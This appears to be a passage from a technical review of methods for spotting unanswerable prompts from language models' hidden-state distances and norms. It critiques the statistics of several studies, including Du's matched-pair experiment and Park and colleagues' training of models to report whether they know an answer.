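How well the score works depends heavily on which heads are chosen. Oblovatny and colleagues tried choosing them without any examples of hallucinations, using collections of sentence pairs in which one sentence may contradict the other. With the SNLI collection, the AUROC on SQuAD was 0.94 for Llama 2 13B but only 0.54 for Llama 2 7B. With MNLI, a similar collection, it was between 0.40 and 0.43 for all three models, so the score tended to rank supported answers as more suspicious than unsupported ones.

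Even a perfect score of this kind would measure whether an answer follows from the documents, not whether the model knows the fact. If a page about *This Is Us* does not mention the DVD release date, a model might recall the right date from training or make one up. Neither date is on the page, so distance from the page gives no clear reason to trust one over the other.

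## Can distance from answerable prompts expose an unanswerable one?

When a prompt comes without documents, a detector can still compare it with prompts that have known answers. Du tested whether unanswerable prompts lie further from such a reference set than answerable ones, and found that they do in mathematics. For factual questions, the study found no reliable difference, but it had only ten pairs, too few to tell whether one exists. The method also makes answerable prompts look closer to the reference set than they should, which inflates several of the scores.

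### Ninety matched pairs

The study has 50 mathematical, 10 factual and 30 code pairs. It covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, in versions trained to follow instructions. In each pair, one element of an answerable prompt changes so that no answer should exist:

| Form | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17 multiplied by 19 | 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter |
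| Mathematics | The next prime number after 29 | The next prime number after the largest prime number |
| Mathematics | The 6th Fibonacci number | The last Fibonacci number |
| Facts | The capital of France | The capital of France in 2050 |
| Facts | The currency of Japan | The currency of Atlantis |
| Code | What `max([3, 1, 4, 1, 5])` returns | What `max([])` returns |
| Code | What `sum([1, 2, 3, 4, 5])` returns | What `sum(itertools.count())` returns |

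An empty list has no largest entry, so asking Python for one raises an error. The function `itertools.count()` counts up forever, so adding up its output never finishes.

Most of the mathematical and code prompts are unanswerable because they break a formal rule, as anyone who knows the rule can check. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026), a follow-up that trains a direction to recognise such prompts, calls this structural impossibility. The question about France in 2050 breaks no such rule. It has no answer yet because 2050 hasn't happened, and it has the same grammar as any other question about a capital. Du hypothesises that an undefined operation disrupts the form of a mathematical question and pushes its vector into an unusual region, whereas a factual question without an answer keeps its ordinary form.

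### From a prompt to a distance

Before measuring distance, Du mean-centres each prompt's averaged last-layer vector h̄ by subtracting m, the average of these vectors over all prompts in the same run. The score is the cosine distance between the centred vector, h̄ − m, and μ, the centroid of the centred vectors for answerable prompts of the same form.

Centring is necessary because hidden states share a large common component, so almost any two of them point in similar directions. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of only 0.02. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine distance of 2.

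The same example shows that centring makes a prompt's score depend on the other prompts in the run. If a run contained only answerable prompts of one form, their average would be both m and the centre of the reference set, so μ would be the zero vector and the cosine distance would be undefined. Half of the prompts in Du's runs were unanswerable, and the calculation uses their vectors, though not their labels. A deployed detector would receive a different mixture of prompts and could therefore give the same prompt a different score.

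Du centred the mathematical and factual prompts together and the code prompts separately. These were the results:

| Form | Model | Distance, answerable | Distance, unanswerable | Gap | p-value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama | 0.676 | 1.055 | 0.379 | <0.0001 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | Qwen | 0.652 | 1.042 | 0.390 | <0.0001 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | Mistral | 0.668 | 1.038 | 0.370 | <0.0001 | 0.83 |
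| Facts | Llama | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.080 | 0.498 | 0.69 |
| Facts | Qwen | 0.303 | 0.361 | 0.058 | 0.566 | 0.66 |
| Facts | Mistral | 0.305 | 0.402 | 0.097 | 0.360 | 0.71 |
| Code | Llama | 0.889 | 1.195 | 0.306 | 0.113 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen | 0.815 | 1.229 | 0.414 | 0.008 | 0.82 |
| Code | Mistral | 0.875 | 1.168 | 0.294 | 0.155 | 0.80 |

The p-values come from a permutation test that shuffles the labels "answerable" and "unanswerable" 5,000 times. After each shuffle, the test recomputes the centroid from the prompts now labeled "answerable". It then counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. For factual prompts in Llama, about half of the shuffles produced a gap of 0.080 or more.

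The permutation test found no signal in the factual prompts beyond what random labels would produce (p = 0.498), although the AUROC of 0.69, taken alone, suggests a modest but real one.

### A head start for answerable prompts

The two figures disagree because each answerable prompt helps to form the centroid from which its own distance is measured, and no unanswerable prompt does. Suppose that n answerable prompts have vectors of length 1 that are all at right angles to one another, so they have nothing in common. Their centroid has length 1/√n, and its dot product with each of them is 1/n. The cosine between a prompt and the centroid is therefore

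$$\frac{1/n}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the vectors for n reference prompts have equal length and are at right angles to each other, each has a cosine of 1/√n with their mean. A new vector at right angles to all of them has a cosine of 0 with that mean, although it is no more unusual than they are. The difference is 0.32 for 10 prompts, 0.18 for 30 and 0.14 for 50.

On that scale, the factual gaps of 0.06 to 0.10 fall well short of chance, the code gaps of 0.29 to 0.41 exceed it, and the mathematical gaps exceed it by far. But real prompts are not at right angles to one another, and the correction matters. Let s be the average cosine between the answerable prompts and their centroid, which is 1 minus the distance in the table. If every pair of prompts has the same cosine c, then

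$$c = \frac{ns^2 - 1}{n - 1}, \qquad \text{head start} = s - \frac{c}{s} = \frac{1 - c}{ns}$$

For Llama's factual prompts, s is 0.674 and n is 10, so c is 0.39 and the head start is 0.09. The reported gap is 0.08. The same calculation gives a head start of 0.08 for both Qwen and Mistral, whose reported gaps are 0.06 and 0.10. For the mathematical prompts, the head start is only 0.05 to 0.06, which leaves a gap of more than 0.3 unexplained.

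Code is a special case because of the separate centring. If the run contained only the 60 code prompts, their centred vectors add up to zero, so the averages of the answerable and unanswerable halves point in opposite directions even if the labels are random. The average cosine between pairs is then about −1/59, and the formula gives a head start of 2/√59, or 0.26. Chance would produce distances of about 0.87 and 1.13. Llama's were 0.89 and 1.20, and Mistral's were 0.88 and 1.17. Only Qwen's gap is clearly larger than chance would explain, and only Qwen's p-value is below 0.05.

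The bell-curve formula applied earlier to norms also gives an estimate of the AUROC that the head start would produce without any signal. It needs the gap divided by the spread within each group, which Du reports for the real gaps as Cohen's d: 1.12 to 1.41 for mathematics, 0.44 to 0.76 for facts and 1.01 to 1.31 for code. Replacing the real gaps by the head start gives these rough figures:

| Form | Reported gap | Gap without any signal | Reported AUROC | AUROC without any signal |
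|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.37–0.39 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.78–0.84 | about 0.55 |
| Facts | 0.06–0.10 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.66–0.71 | about 0.68 |
| Code | 0.29–0.41 | 0.26 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.72–0.76 |

So 0.5 is the wrong baseline for these AUROCs. The method would give the same factual scores if answerable and unanswerable questions had identical vectors on average, and this built-in bias also explains most of the apparent success on code. Subtracting the bias from the mathematical gaps would lower those scores to about 0.75 to 0.80, which is still respectable.

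The permutation test is not affected, because after each shuffle the prompts that form the centroid have the same advantage. This advantage also explains why two of the three p-values for code are not significant even though the effect sizes are large. It centres the shuffled gaps on roughly 0.26 instead of zero, so the permutation test gives much larger p-values than an ordinary t-test, which would give about 0.0001 for 30 prompts per group and a d of 1.01. Du attributes the result to high variance within the groups, but Cohen's d already accounts for that variance.

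The usual remedy is to leave each answerable prompt out of the centroid when computing that prompt's distance. Du does not report doing this. The follow-up by Du and Hu avoids the problem by scoring only prompts that were not used to build the reference.

### Ten pairs are too few for a factual null

Du argues that the factual result "is not underpowered", since the mathematical effect was already significant when the mathematical set had ten pairs. This shows only that ten pairs are enough to detect an effect as large as the mathematical one, and a smaller effect might need more.

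The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with n prompts in each of two independent groups, it is approximately

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(d\sqrt{n/2} - 1.645\right)$$

where Φ is the same function as in the AUROC formula. With ten prompts per group, an effect of 0.44 gives Φ(0.98 − 1.645), or 25%, and an effect of 0.76 gives Φ(1.70 − 1.645), or 52%. Allowing for the small sample lowers the figures slightly, to 24% and 50%. If the true effects were as large as the observed ones, such a test would miss them between half and three quarters of the time. To reach the conventional 80%, it would need about 22 pairs for the larger effect and 64 for the smaller. With ten pairs, only effects of about 1.1 or more meet that standard, and the mathematical effects start at 1.12.

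The observed effect sizes also include the head start, so they overestimate any factual signal. Subtracting it leaves gaps of about −0.01, −0.02 and 0.01 for the three models, so the best estimate is that average distance carries no factual signal. But with ten prompts per group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.06, so a true difference of 0.1 in either direction would fit the data. The agreement between the models adds little evidence because all three received the same ten pairs. Those pairs also include only a few examples each of future events, invented entities and counterfactual premises.

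The follow-up by Du and Hu does not retest this result. Its factual questions come from SQuAD 2.0, where the supplied passage lacks the answer, and it has no set of questions about future events or invented places.

### How centring favours mathematics

Even a larger factual set might give smaller gaps than mathematics, for a reason that has nothing to do with answerability. If the joint run contained all 100 mathematical and 20 factual prompts, its mean lies five times closer to the mathematical average than to the factual one. Suppose the two averages are 6 units apart. After centring, mathematical prompts share a component of only 1 unit and factual prompts share one of 5 units in the opposite direction. Suppose also that each prompt has a component of its own, 3 units long and at right angles to the shared one. Now move one prompt of each form 1 unit towards the other form:

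| Prompt | Distance to own centroid before | Distance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 1 − 1/√10 = 0.68 | 1 − 0/3 = 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Factual | 1 − 5/√34 = 0.14 | 1 − 4/5 = 0.20 | 0.06 |

The same movement measures five times as large in mathematics, only because there are more mathematical prompts. The measured distances for answerable prompts are consistent with this, at 0.65 to 0.68 for mathematics and 0.30 to 0.33 for facts. Part of the contrast might disappear with equal numbers of each form.

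This fits poorly with Du's explanation, which depends on mathematics being a tight cluster that undefined operations disrupt. Mathematics was the tightest cluster in a preliminary experiment without matched pairs, where the average distance within the class was 0.33 for Llama and 0.42 for Qwen, but in the matched-pair experiment the factual prompts lie close to their centroid instead. Du and Hu later re-examined a related claim, that detection accuracy varies between datasets with the tightness of the cluster. The correlation was −0.95 in the earlier analysis and −0.15 on their newer pipeline.

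The preliminary experiment supports a more modest claim, that distance mainly reflects the form of a prompt. Its third group consisted of questions with unknown answers, and their average pointed in roughly the same direction as that of ordinary factual questions, with cosines of 0.41 in Llama and 0.58 in Qwen. The cosine between the factual and mathematical averages was about −0.84. Du describes this as near-orthogonal, but the angle is about 147 degrees, which is closer to opposite.

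### Nineteen prompts that drift towards facts

Of the 50 unanswerable mathematical prompts, 19 were closer to the factual centroid than to the mathematical one in all three models. Du takes this as strong evidence that the signal comes from the structure of the prompt rather than quirks of one model. The signal probably does come from the prompt, but centring two groups together puts their averages on opposite sides of the mean, so a mathematical prompt more than about 90 degrees from its own centroid will tend to be nearer the factual one whether or not it resembles a factual question. We would also expect the models to agree if all three responded to unusual words.

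The 19 prompts fall into three kinds: extreme or infinite objects such as the last Fibonacci number, unbounded totals such as the sum of all natural numbers, and unknown quantities such as the moons of Jupiter. Du considers the list consistent with detecting formal impossibility. But none of the 19 is an undefined operation, such as the square root of −169 in the real numbers or the logarithm of 10 to base 1, although these are the purest cases of formal impossibility in the full prompt set. Their wording also differs least from that of answerable prompts, since "base 1" differs from "base 2" by one digit.

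The study does not report separate scores for these kinds of prompts, but the 19 alone could account for much of the result. If they ranked above every answerable prompt and the other 31 ranked no better than chance, the AUROC would be 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5, or 0.69.

Wording is the main rival explanation. "What is 17 multiplied by 19?" has six words, while its partner about Jupiter has twelve, several of them from astronomy. Such a prompt could well move towards the factual centroid just because half of it reads like a factual question. Other mathematical edits replace a numeral with a phrase, such as "29" with "the largest prime number". The factual edits are lighter. They replace "Japan" with "Atlantis", or add "in 2050" to the end of a question, which leaves the hidden states of the earlier words unchanged. A larger gap in mathematics might therefore reflect larger edits. Du says that the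 design rules out length, domain and surface form as confounds, but concedes in the limitations that the unanswerable mathematical and code prompts may be lexically unusual. An answerable prompt such as "What is 17 multiplied by the number of days in a week?" would help separate the two explanations.

Some of the prompts may be answerable. Astronomers keep a count of Jupiter's known moons, so 17 times that count is a definite number on any given date, even if the model's figure is outdated. The number of active volcanoes is similar, although it depends on the definition of "active". Many mathematicians define 0⁰ as 1, and Python returns 1 for it. When Du and Hu built a larger set of 800 mathematical pairs, they excluded unknown real-world quantities, future values, 0⁰ and "largest prime" because standard conventions give them answers. The exclusion of "largest prime" is debatable, since a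 prompt asking for that number has no numerical answer. The new rules remove several of the original examples, including some from the kinds of prompt that had drifted furthest.

### The peak in the early layers

For 20 of the mathematical pairs, Du repeated the measurement at every layer. The gap was largest at layer 2 in Llama, layer 4 in Mistral and layer 5 in Qwen, where it reached 0.98 to 1.09. It shrank to 0.44 to 0.48 by the last layer. The unanswerable prompts stayed at about the same distance from the centroid at every layer, while the answerable ones moved away from it in the deeper layers.

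Differences in wording would explain an early peak at least as well as Du's conclusion that the network detects structural violations early, before it selects a reply. After two layers, a token's vector still depends heavily on the token itself, and determining that a logarithm to base 1 is undefined presumably takes more processing than detecting the word "infinity".

Averaging could make the score depend on prompt length, because the first token often has an enormous norm in the middle layers. Suppose that this norm is 1,000 and the direction is the same for every prompt. The token then contributes 100 to the average vector of a ten-token prompt but only 62.5 to that of a sixteen-token prompt. Centring the two prompts on their mean leaves +18.75 and −18.75 along that direction. If the other tokens have norms of around 20, this difference could outweigh everything else, and the score would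 then separate short prompts from long ones. Du tried to keep the lengths in each pair approximately equal, but they were not always close, as in the Jupiter pair, and the study does not report the result without the first token.

In a small pilot, Du and Hu trained probes on the last token of the prompt and found that answerable and unanswerable prompts separated best at layers 13 to 19 of the Mistral, Llama and Qwen models they tested. They matched the lengths of the two kinds of prompt so closely that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.498. The pilot differs from the earlier study in its prompts, its choice of token and its use of training, so we can't tell which difference moved the peak. But the result does mean that the early peak is not a general property of how these models represent impossible questions.

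### Comparison with what the models say

Du compared distance with two signals that require the model to answer first. One looks for words such as "undefined" or "cannot" in the reply. The other samples five replies and measures how much they disagree. The AUROCs were:

| Form | Model | Distance | Refusal words | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics | Qwen | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
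| Mathematics | Mistral | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Facts | Llama | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Facts | Qwen | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Facts | Mistral | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Code | Llama | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Code | Qwen | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Code | Mistral | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Only the distance scores include the head start, so the comparison is fair only for mathematics, if at all. The distance scores would still lead there after correcting for the head start, though narrowly for Qwen. Du attributes the poor performance of disagreement to the models' tendency to give the same invented answer every time.

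Qwen's AUROC of 0.00 means that its replies to every answerable question varied more than its replies to every unanswerable one, so reversing the score would separate the ten pairs perfectly. Du attributes the value to Qwen replying to answerable factual questions with consistent refusals, which would eliminate the signal, but a missing signal would give an AUROC of about 0.5. For factual questions, the score measured how many words the replies had in common. Perhaps Qwen declined the unanswerable questions in nearly identical words and phrased its real answers more freely.

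Du and Hu later added a stronger baseline, semantic entropy. With ten samples for each of 100 mathematical prompts in Llama, semantic entropy scored 0.625 and distance scored 0.841.

Distance is less effective at flagging unanswerable prompts than its AUROC suggests. Du set the cut-off halfway between the average distances of the answerable and unanswerable prompts, which requires labelled unanswerable prompts even though the score itself does not. For mathematics, F1 was 0.69 to 0.71. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable prompts that the detector flags. When half of the prompts are unanswerable, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 0.67.

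A large distance is also weak evidence of what the model will do. Du classified Llama's and Qwen's replies to the first 20 unanswerable mathematical prompts. Both models invented answers to 10. Llama refused 5 and partly answered 5, while Qwen refused 7 and partly answered 3. Llama refused none of its four most distant prompts, which Du counts as evidence that distance predicts behaviour. But Llama refused only 5 of the 20, so four prompts picked at random would include no refusals 28% of the time.

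By contrast, the prompts Qwen refused included the two with the greatest distances, one about the prime after the largest prime and the other about the value of π for a square. These two also had the greatest distances in Llama, which invented answers to both. Du suggests that later training shapes how a model acts on the anomaly but not the anomaly itself. That is plausible, but Llama and Qwen also differ in original training data and architecture, and the study did not compare versions of the same model before and after instruction training.

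## Why do meta questions and other unanswerable prompts sit so close to factual ones?

An unanswerable question often differs from an answerable one by only a word or two, so their vectors will be close together if they mainly reflect the words in each prompt. This may be why Du found no reliable gap between answerable and unanswerable factual prompts. Similar wording is also a reason to expect meta questions to lie close to factual ones, though nobody appears to have measured this. That expectation rests on simple arithmetic and on studies of similar edits, such as adding "not".

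### Counting shared words

The question "In which year did Russia sell the territory of Alaska to America?" has twelve different words, each counted here as one token for simplicity. Changing "Alaska" to "Atlantis" makes it unanswerable. Putting "Can you correctly answer this:" in front of the original question turns it into a meta question.

Suppose that every token has a vector of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of all other tokens, and that a question's embedding is the average of its token vectors. If two questions have m and n different tokens and k tokens in common, the cosine between their embeddings is

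$$\cos\theta = \frac{k/(mn)}{(1/\sqrt{m})(1/\sqrt{n})} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

Compared with the Alaska question, three other prompts come out as follows:

| Prompt | Tokens | Shared tokens | Cosine | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same question about Atlantis | 12 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| The Alaska question as a meta question | 17 | 12 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| "In which year did Edmund Hillary reach the summit of Mount Everest?" | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

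The Everest question is much farther from the Alaska question than the unanswerable and meta questions are, even though it is the only one of the three that asks for a fact and has an answer.

Measuring from a centroid does not help. Suppose every question in the reference set is answerable and contains "in", "which", "year", "did", "the" and "of", and none of their other words appear in the Alaska or Atlantis question. Then only those six words contribute to the cosine with the centroid, so the two questions get exactly the same score.

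In this model, the norm depends only on the number of tokens. It is 1/√12, or 0.29, for each of the twelve-word questions and 1/√17, or 0.24, for the meta question. A detector that treats a small norm as a sign of ignorance would therefore be more likely to flag the meta question, but only because it is longer.

The toy model leaves out centring, which subtracts the run's average and so removes what its prompts have in common. If that average consists almost entirely of the six common words, centring lowers the cosine with the Alaska question from 0.92 to 0.83 for the Atlantis version, from 0.84 to 0.71 for the meta question, and from 0.50 to 0 for the Everest question. All the distances increase, but centring separates topics much more than it separates Alaska from Atlantis.

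The model also does not account for how training changes an encoder's vectors. Developers usually train encoders to place texts with similar meanings together, which can bring paraphrases close even if they share few words.

The largest omission is context, because a real token's vector depends on the words before it. *The Shape of Wisdom* plots questions about people, towns and films by their hidden states at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 1, they all lie in one cloud. By layer 15, most have separated into groups by the country the model gives as its answer. The plots use directions chosen to separate the countries, so they exaggerate how distinct the groups are in the full space. Even so, word overlap can't explain the grouping. If a model answers an unanswerable question with "India", the question's hidden state may well end up near those of ordinary questions with the same answer,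 although the study did not test this.

### Words that come too late

Later words can't affect earlier hidden states, so the two prompts about Barack Obama had identical norms at his name. Likewise, "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of France in 2050?" have the same norm at "France" in every layer, although only the first has an answer. This is true regardless of the model's size or how well it was trained.

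The extra words in a meta question can affect the hidden state at a name only if they come before it. In "Do you know the capital of France?", the hidden state at "France" can reflect "Do you know", so its norm may change. In "The capital of France: do you know it?", the extra words come after "France" and can't affect the hidden state there.

An average over all tokens includes the later words, but the identical early tokens still count towards it. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two sentences that both begin "She loves summer". In one the woman dislikes the heat, and in the other she enjoys the warm evenings. Averaging overstates their similarity because the vectors for the shared opening contain nothing about what follows.

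Springer and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with sentences written by GPT-4. The model's averaged vectors were poor at showing which candidate was closer in meaning when the candidates differed only in their second halves, but worked well when they differed in their first halves. The problem also appeared in ordinary text, including a pair of sentences that human raters had scored 0 out of 5 for similarity. Both began with nearly the same words about "the best thing" to do, but the advice in one was to know your stuff and in the other to overcome fussiness.

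Springer and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and averaged only the vectors of the second copy's tokens, each of which can draw on the whole first copy. This improved Mistral-7B's results on standard embedding tasks by nearly 10 points. The same method would let the vector at the second "France" reflect "in 2050", but they tested similarity of meaning, not whether questions have answers.

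Reading the last token is another way to include the whole prompt, but Springer and colleagues found that last-token vectors depended too much on the words near the end. Adding one random token to each sentence sharply reduced the accuracy of last-token vectors but had little effect on averages over the repeated sentence. This dependence is a weakness when comparing general meaning, but it may matter less when every prompt ends with the same few tokens, as prompts to chat models usually do.

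### When norm and distance fail together

If a small edit barely moves a vector, neither its norm nor its Euclidean distance from a reference point can change much. This follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two sides combined. For vectors a and b and any fixed point p,

$$\big|\,\|a-p\| - \|b-p\|\,\big| \le \|a-b\|$$

If p is zero, the left side is the difference between the two vectors' norms. If p is a centroid, it is the difference between their distances from that centroid. The same limit applies to the difference between their distances from their nearest reference examples.

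Suppose the hidden state for the Alaska question has norm 100 and the one for the Atlantis question lies 3 units away. The second norm must then be between 97 and 103, and the two vectors' distances from the centroid can differ by at most 3. If ordinary questions have norms anywhere from 80 to 120 and a similar spread of distances, a change this small won't stand out in either signal. Combining the two scores would not help much, because the small distance between the vectors limits how much either score can change.

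Either signal could still work despite the limit. If the norms of ordinary questions varied by only 1 unit, a difference of 3 would be easy to detect. Two vectors can also have equal norms and be far apart, so distance may work even when the norm fails.

Cosine distance has no such limit, because two vectors can point in the same direction even when one is twice as long as the other. A high cosine also doesn't guarantee a small Euclidean distance. Two vectors of length 100 with a cosine of 0.92 are 40 units apart, so a detector could still find a difference between them.

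### Close but separable

Two groups of vectors can be very close together and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose every unanswerable prompt differs from its answerable partner by 1 unit in the same direction, and ordinary questions do not vary in that direction. If the vectors have length 100, the cosine distance within a pair is only about 0.00005, but a detector that measured only that direction would classify every prompt correctly. Ordinary distance fails because it gives the useful direction no more weight than thousands of irrelevant ones.

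Negation is a good test of this possibility because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while changing only one word. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Across nine encoder versions, the sentence's cosine similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 with the negation and between 0.82 and 0.95 with the paraphrase. The negation was closer to the original than the paraphrase was in eight versions, and the two tied in the ninth.

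Cao repeated the comparison on a large collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. For pairs rated 0.2 or lower, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to the second sentence in 99% of cases. This is not necessarily an error, because a sentence and its negation share a topic. But for pairs rated above 0.8, whose meanings were nearly the same, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to the second than to its own negation in only 77% of cases.

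*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes the same weakness, using "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" as an example, and extends the comparison to hedged statements about whether global warming is real. Hedging is closer to the problem of meta questions than negation is, because it changes how certain a statement is but not its subject.

The encoders still retained information about negation, though, and Cao recovered some of it without retraining them. For each vector entry, Cao measured how much it helped to place paraphrases closer than negations in a set of examples, then increased the weights of the most useful entries.

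A three-entry example shows why this can work. Let the entries stand for topic, wording and polarity:

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with original | Cosine with polarity weighted 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | (10, −3, 1) | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Negation | (10, 3, −1) | 0.98 | 0.69 |

With the same vectors, the negation looks closer under equal weights because it uses the same words, but the paraphrase looks closer when polarity gets more weight. Real vectors rarely have one entry devoted to polarity, so Cao's method has to use examples to estimate which entries are useful.

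*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the effect of "not" in the text encoders of vision-language models, which match text to images. Adding "not" moved a concept's vector by 31% of its length. If both vectors have length 1, their cosine is about 0.95, in line with Cao's figures. The shifts for different concepts had fairly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated shifts would have cosines near 0. But the shared direction was only moderately useful for ranking images by whether they fitted the negated text, with an AUROC of 0.70.

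Small differences in meaning are also hard to detect from the distances between a language model's own vectors. In *Ambiguity Resolution in Text-to-Structured Data Mapping*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied a request to show all Spanish-speaking gate agents and pilots, which could mean all pilots or only those who speak Spanish. They hoped to detect ambiguous requests by checking whether the two interpretations were further from each other than from the request. In the last layer of Llama-3.3-70B, the interpretations were 0.13 apart, but one was 0.17 from the request and the other 0.092.

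They then measured distance using sparse autoencoder features, keeping only those that responded to the whole sentence and not to its individual words. On that scale, the interpretations were 0.043 apart, and the request was closer to each of them, at 0.039 and 0.027, which was the pattern they had hoped for. This is one example, chosen to illustrate the method, but it shows again that a model's vectors can contain information that ordinary distance misses.

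The best evidence on unanswerable questions comes from mathematics. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that linear probes distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones well above chance in every model tested.

### Where meta questions probably lie

The studies of negation make it plausible that adding "Can you correctly answer this:" to a question would also leave most of its embedding unchanged. But the phrase adds several words and changes the kind of reply needed, so it could have a larger effect than "not". The distance between a meta question and the direct one probably also depends on where one measures it.

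A direct question and a meta question on the same topic are likely to have close vectors, whether the vectors come from a separate encoder, which represents the topic, or from an average of the tested model's hidden states, which includes many tokens the questions share. At the last token, however, the model is about to name a year or a person after the direct question, and to answer "Yes" or "No" after the meta question. If late layers group prompts by their coming answer, as in *The Shape of Wisdom*, the two hidden states at that token could be far apart in those layers.

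Closeness to factual questions is a problem for meta questions because the right answer depends on what the model knows as well as on the question. A model asked whether it knows when Alaska was sold should answer "Yes" if it does and "No" if it doesn't. A separate encoder gives the question the same vector in both cases. A distance score computed from the tested model's own vectors could in principle reflect the difference, but only if not knowing the fact shifts the vector more than an ordinary change of topic does.

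Existing datasets could be used to measure directly how close these prompts lie to factual ones. Park and colleagues have thousands of trivia questions in both direct and meta form. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) collects unanswerable questions in five categories, along with answerable counterparts. Both studies examined the models' replies, not the distances between prompts.

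### Asking a model whether it knows

Park and colleagues put questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia with short answers, to models both directly and with the words "Do you know the answer to the following question?" They measured how well the replies matched with

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

H is the share of "Yes" replies among questions the model answered correctly when asked directly, and F is the share among those it got wrong. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. d′ is 0 whenever a model says "Yes" equally often in both groups. Park and colleagues treat a d′ of 1 as moderate and 2.5 as close to perfect.

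H and F follow from the accuracies and error rates in the paper:

| Model | Direct accuracy | "Yes" when right (H) | "Yes" when wrong (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemma3 4B | 47% | 20% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |

Even the commercial models, all from 2025, claimed to know the answers to most of the questions they got wrong. They also denied knowing answers they could give. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it did not know an answer, it was right 82% of the time when asked the question directly. Gemma3 4B's replies about whether it knew an answer contained almost no information about which questions it could answer.

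Park and colleagues also ranked questions by the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For three sizes of Qwen2.5, this gave AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.68. The model computes those probabilities from its final hidden state, so that state contained some information about whether the direct answer would be right, even when the most likely reply was wrong.

Park and colleagues found more inconsistency with a third format, in which they asked the direct question again but told the model to return "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They compared whether the original direct answer was right, whether the model claimed to know it, and whether it attempted an answer in the new format. In the untrained Qwen2.5 models, all three agreed for only 29% to 35% of questions.

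### What training changes

To make the replies more consistent, Park and colleagues made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. They scored each copy on pairs of direct and meta questions and moved the original weights towards the changes that scored best. A right direct answer earned one point, and a meta reply that matched that result earned another. When they rewarded only the match, a model learned to answer "I don't know" to every direct question, which made "No" the right meta reply every time.

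With both rewards, d′ rose to between 0.89 and 1.02 in all five open models. In Qwen2.5 3B, H rose from 23% to 71% and F from 15% to 31%. AUROC reached about 0.75 for all three Qwen2.5 models. The three formats also agreed more often, on 46% to 60% of questions, although training never used the "I don't know" instruction. On three other question sets, d′ improved for every Qwen2.5 model without further training.

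Training a model to refuse did not have the same effect. Park and colleagues applied R-Tuning, which teaches a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge, to Qwen2.5 1.5B before its instruction training. The model became much better at the refusal task, but its d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. Learning when to refuse direct questions evidently did not teach it to answer meta questions correctly.

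A model's d′ could also rise because it learns that certain topics are usually easy. To rule this out, Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of a set of facts about fictional events, so that recognising real names or topics would not reveal which facts it knew. The model answered 52% of the questions correctly. After training on direct and meta questions from TriviaQA, its d′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model draws on its internal state.

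Their other figures greatly weaken this result. After the training, the model answered 51.09% of the fictional questions correctly, so replying "No" to every meta question would have matched its performance 48.91% of the time. Its actual replies matched 48.97% of the time. With such a small difference, d′ can be positive only if the model rarely replied "Yes", and a d′ of 0.65 implies that it did so for roughly one question in a thousand. Unless the table contains an error, the model denied knowing nearly all the facts it had just learned, and the d′ of 0.65 depends on a handful of "Yes" replies.

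The results on real trivia are more convincing because the models said both "Yes" and "No" often enough for d′ to be meaningful. They show that training can help a model use the information it contains, but not where that information is or how far apart the prompts are.

### A familiar name and a guessed paper

A familiar name can make a model attempt an answer even when it can't recall the fact. For example, when a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it could not confidently name one.

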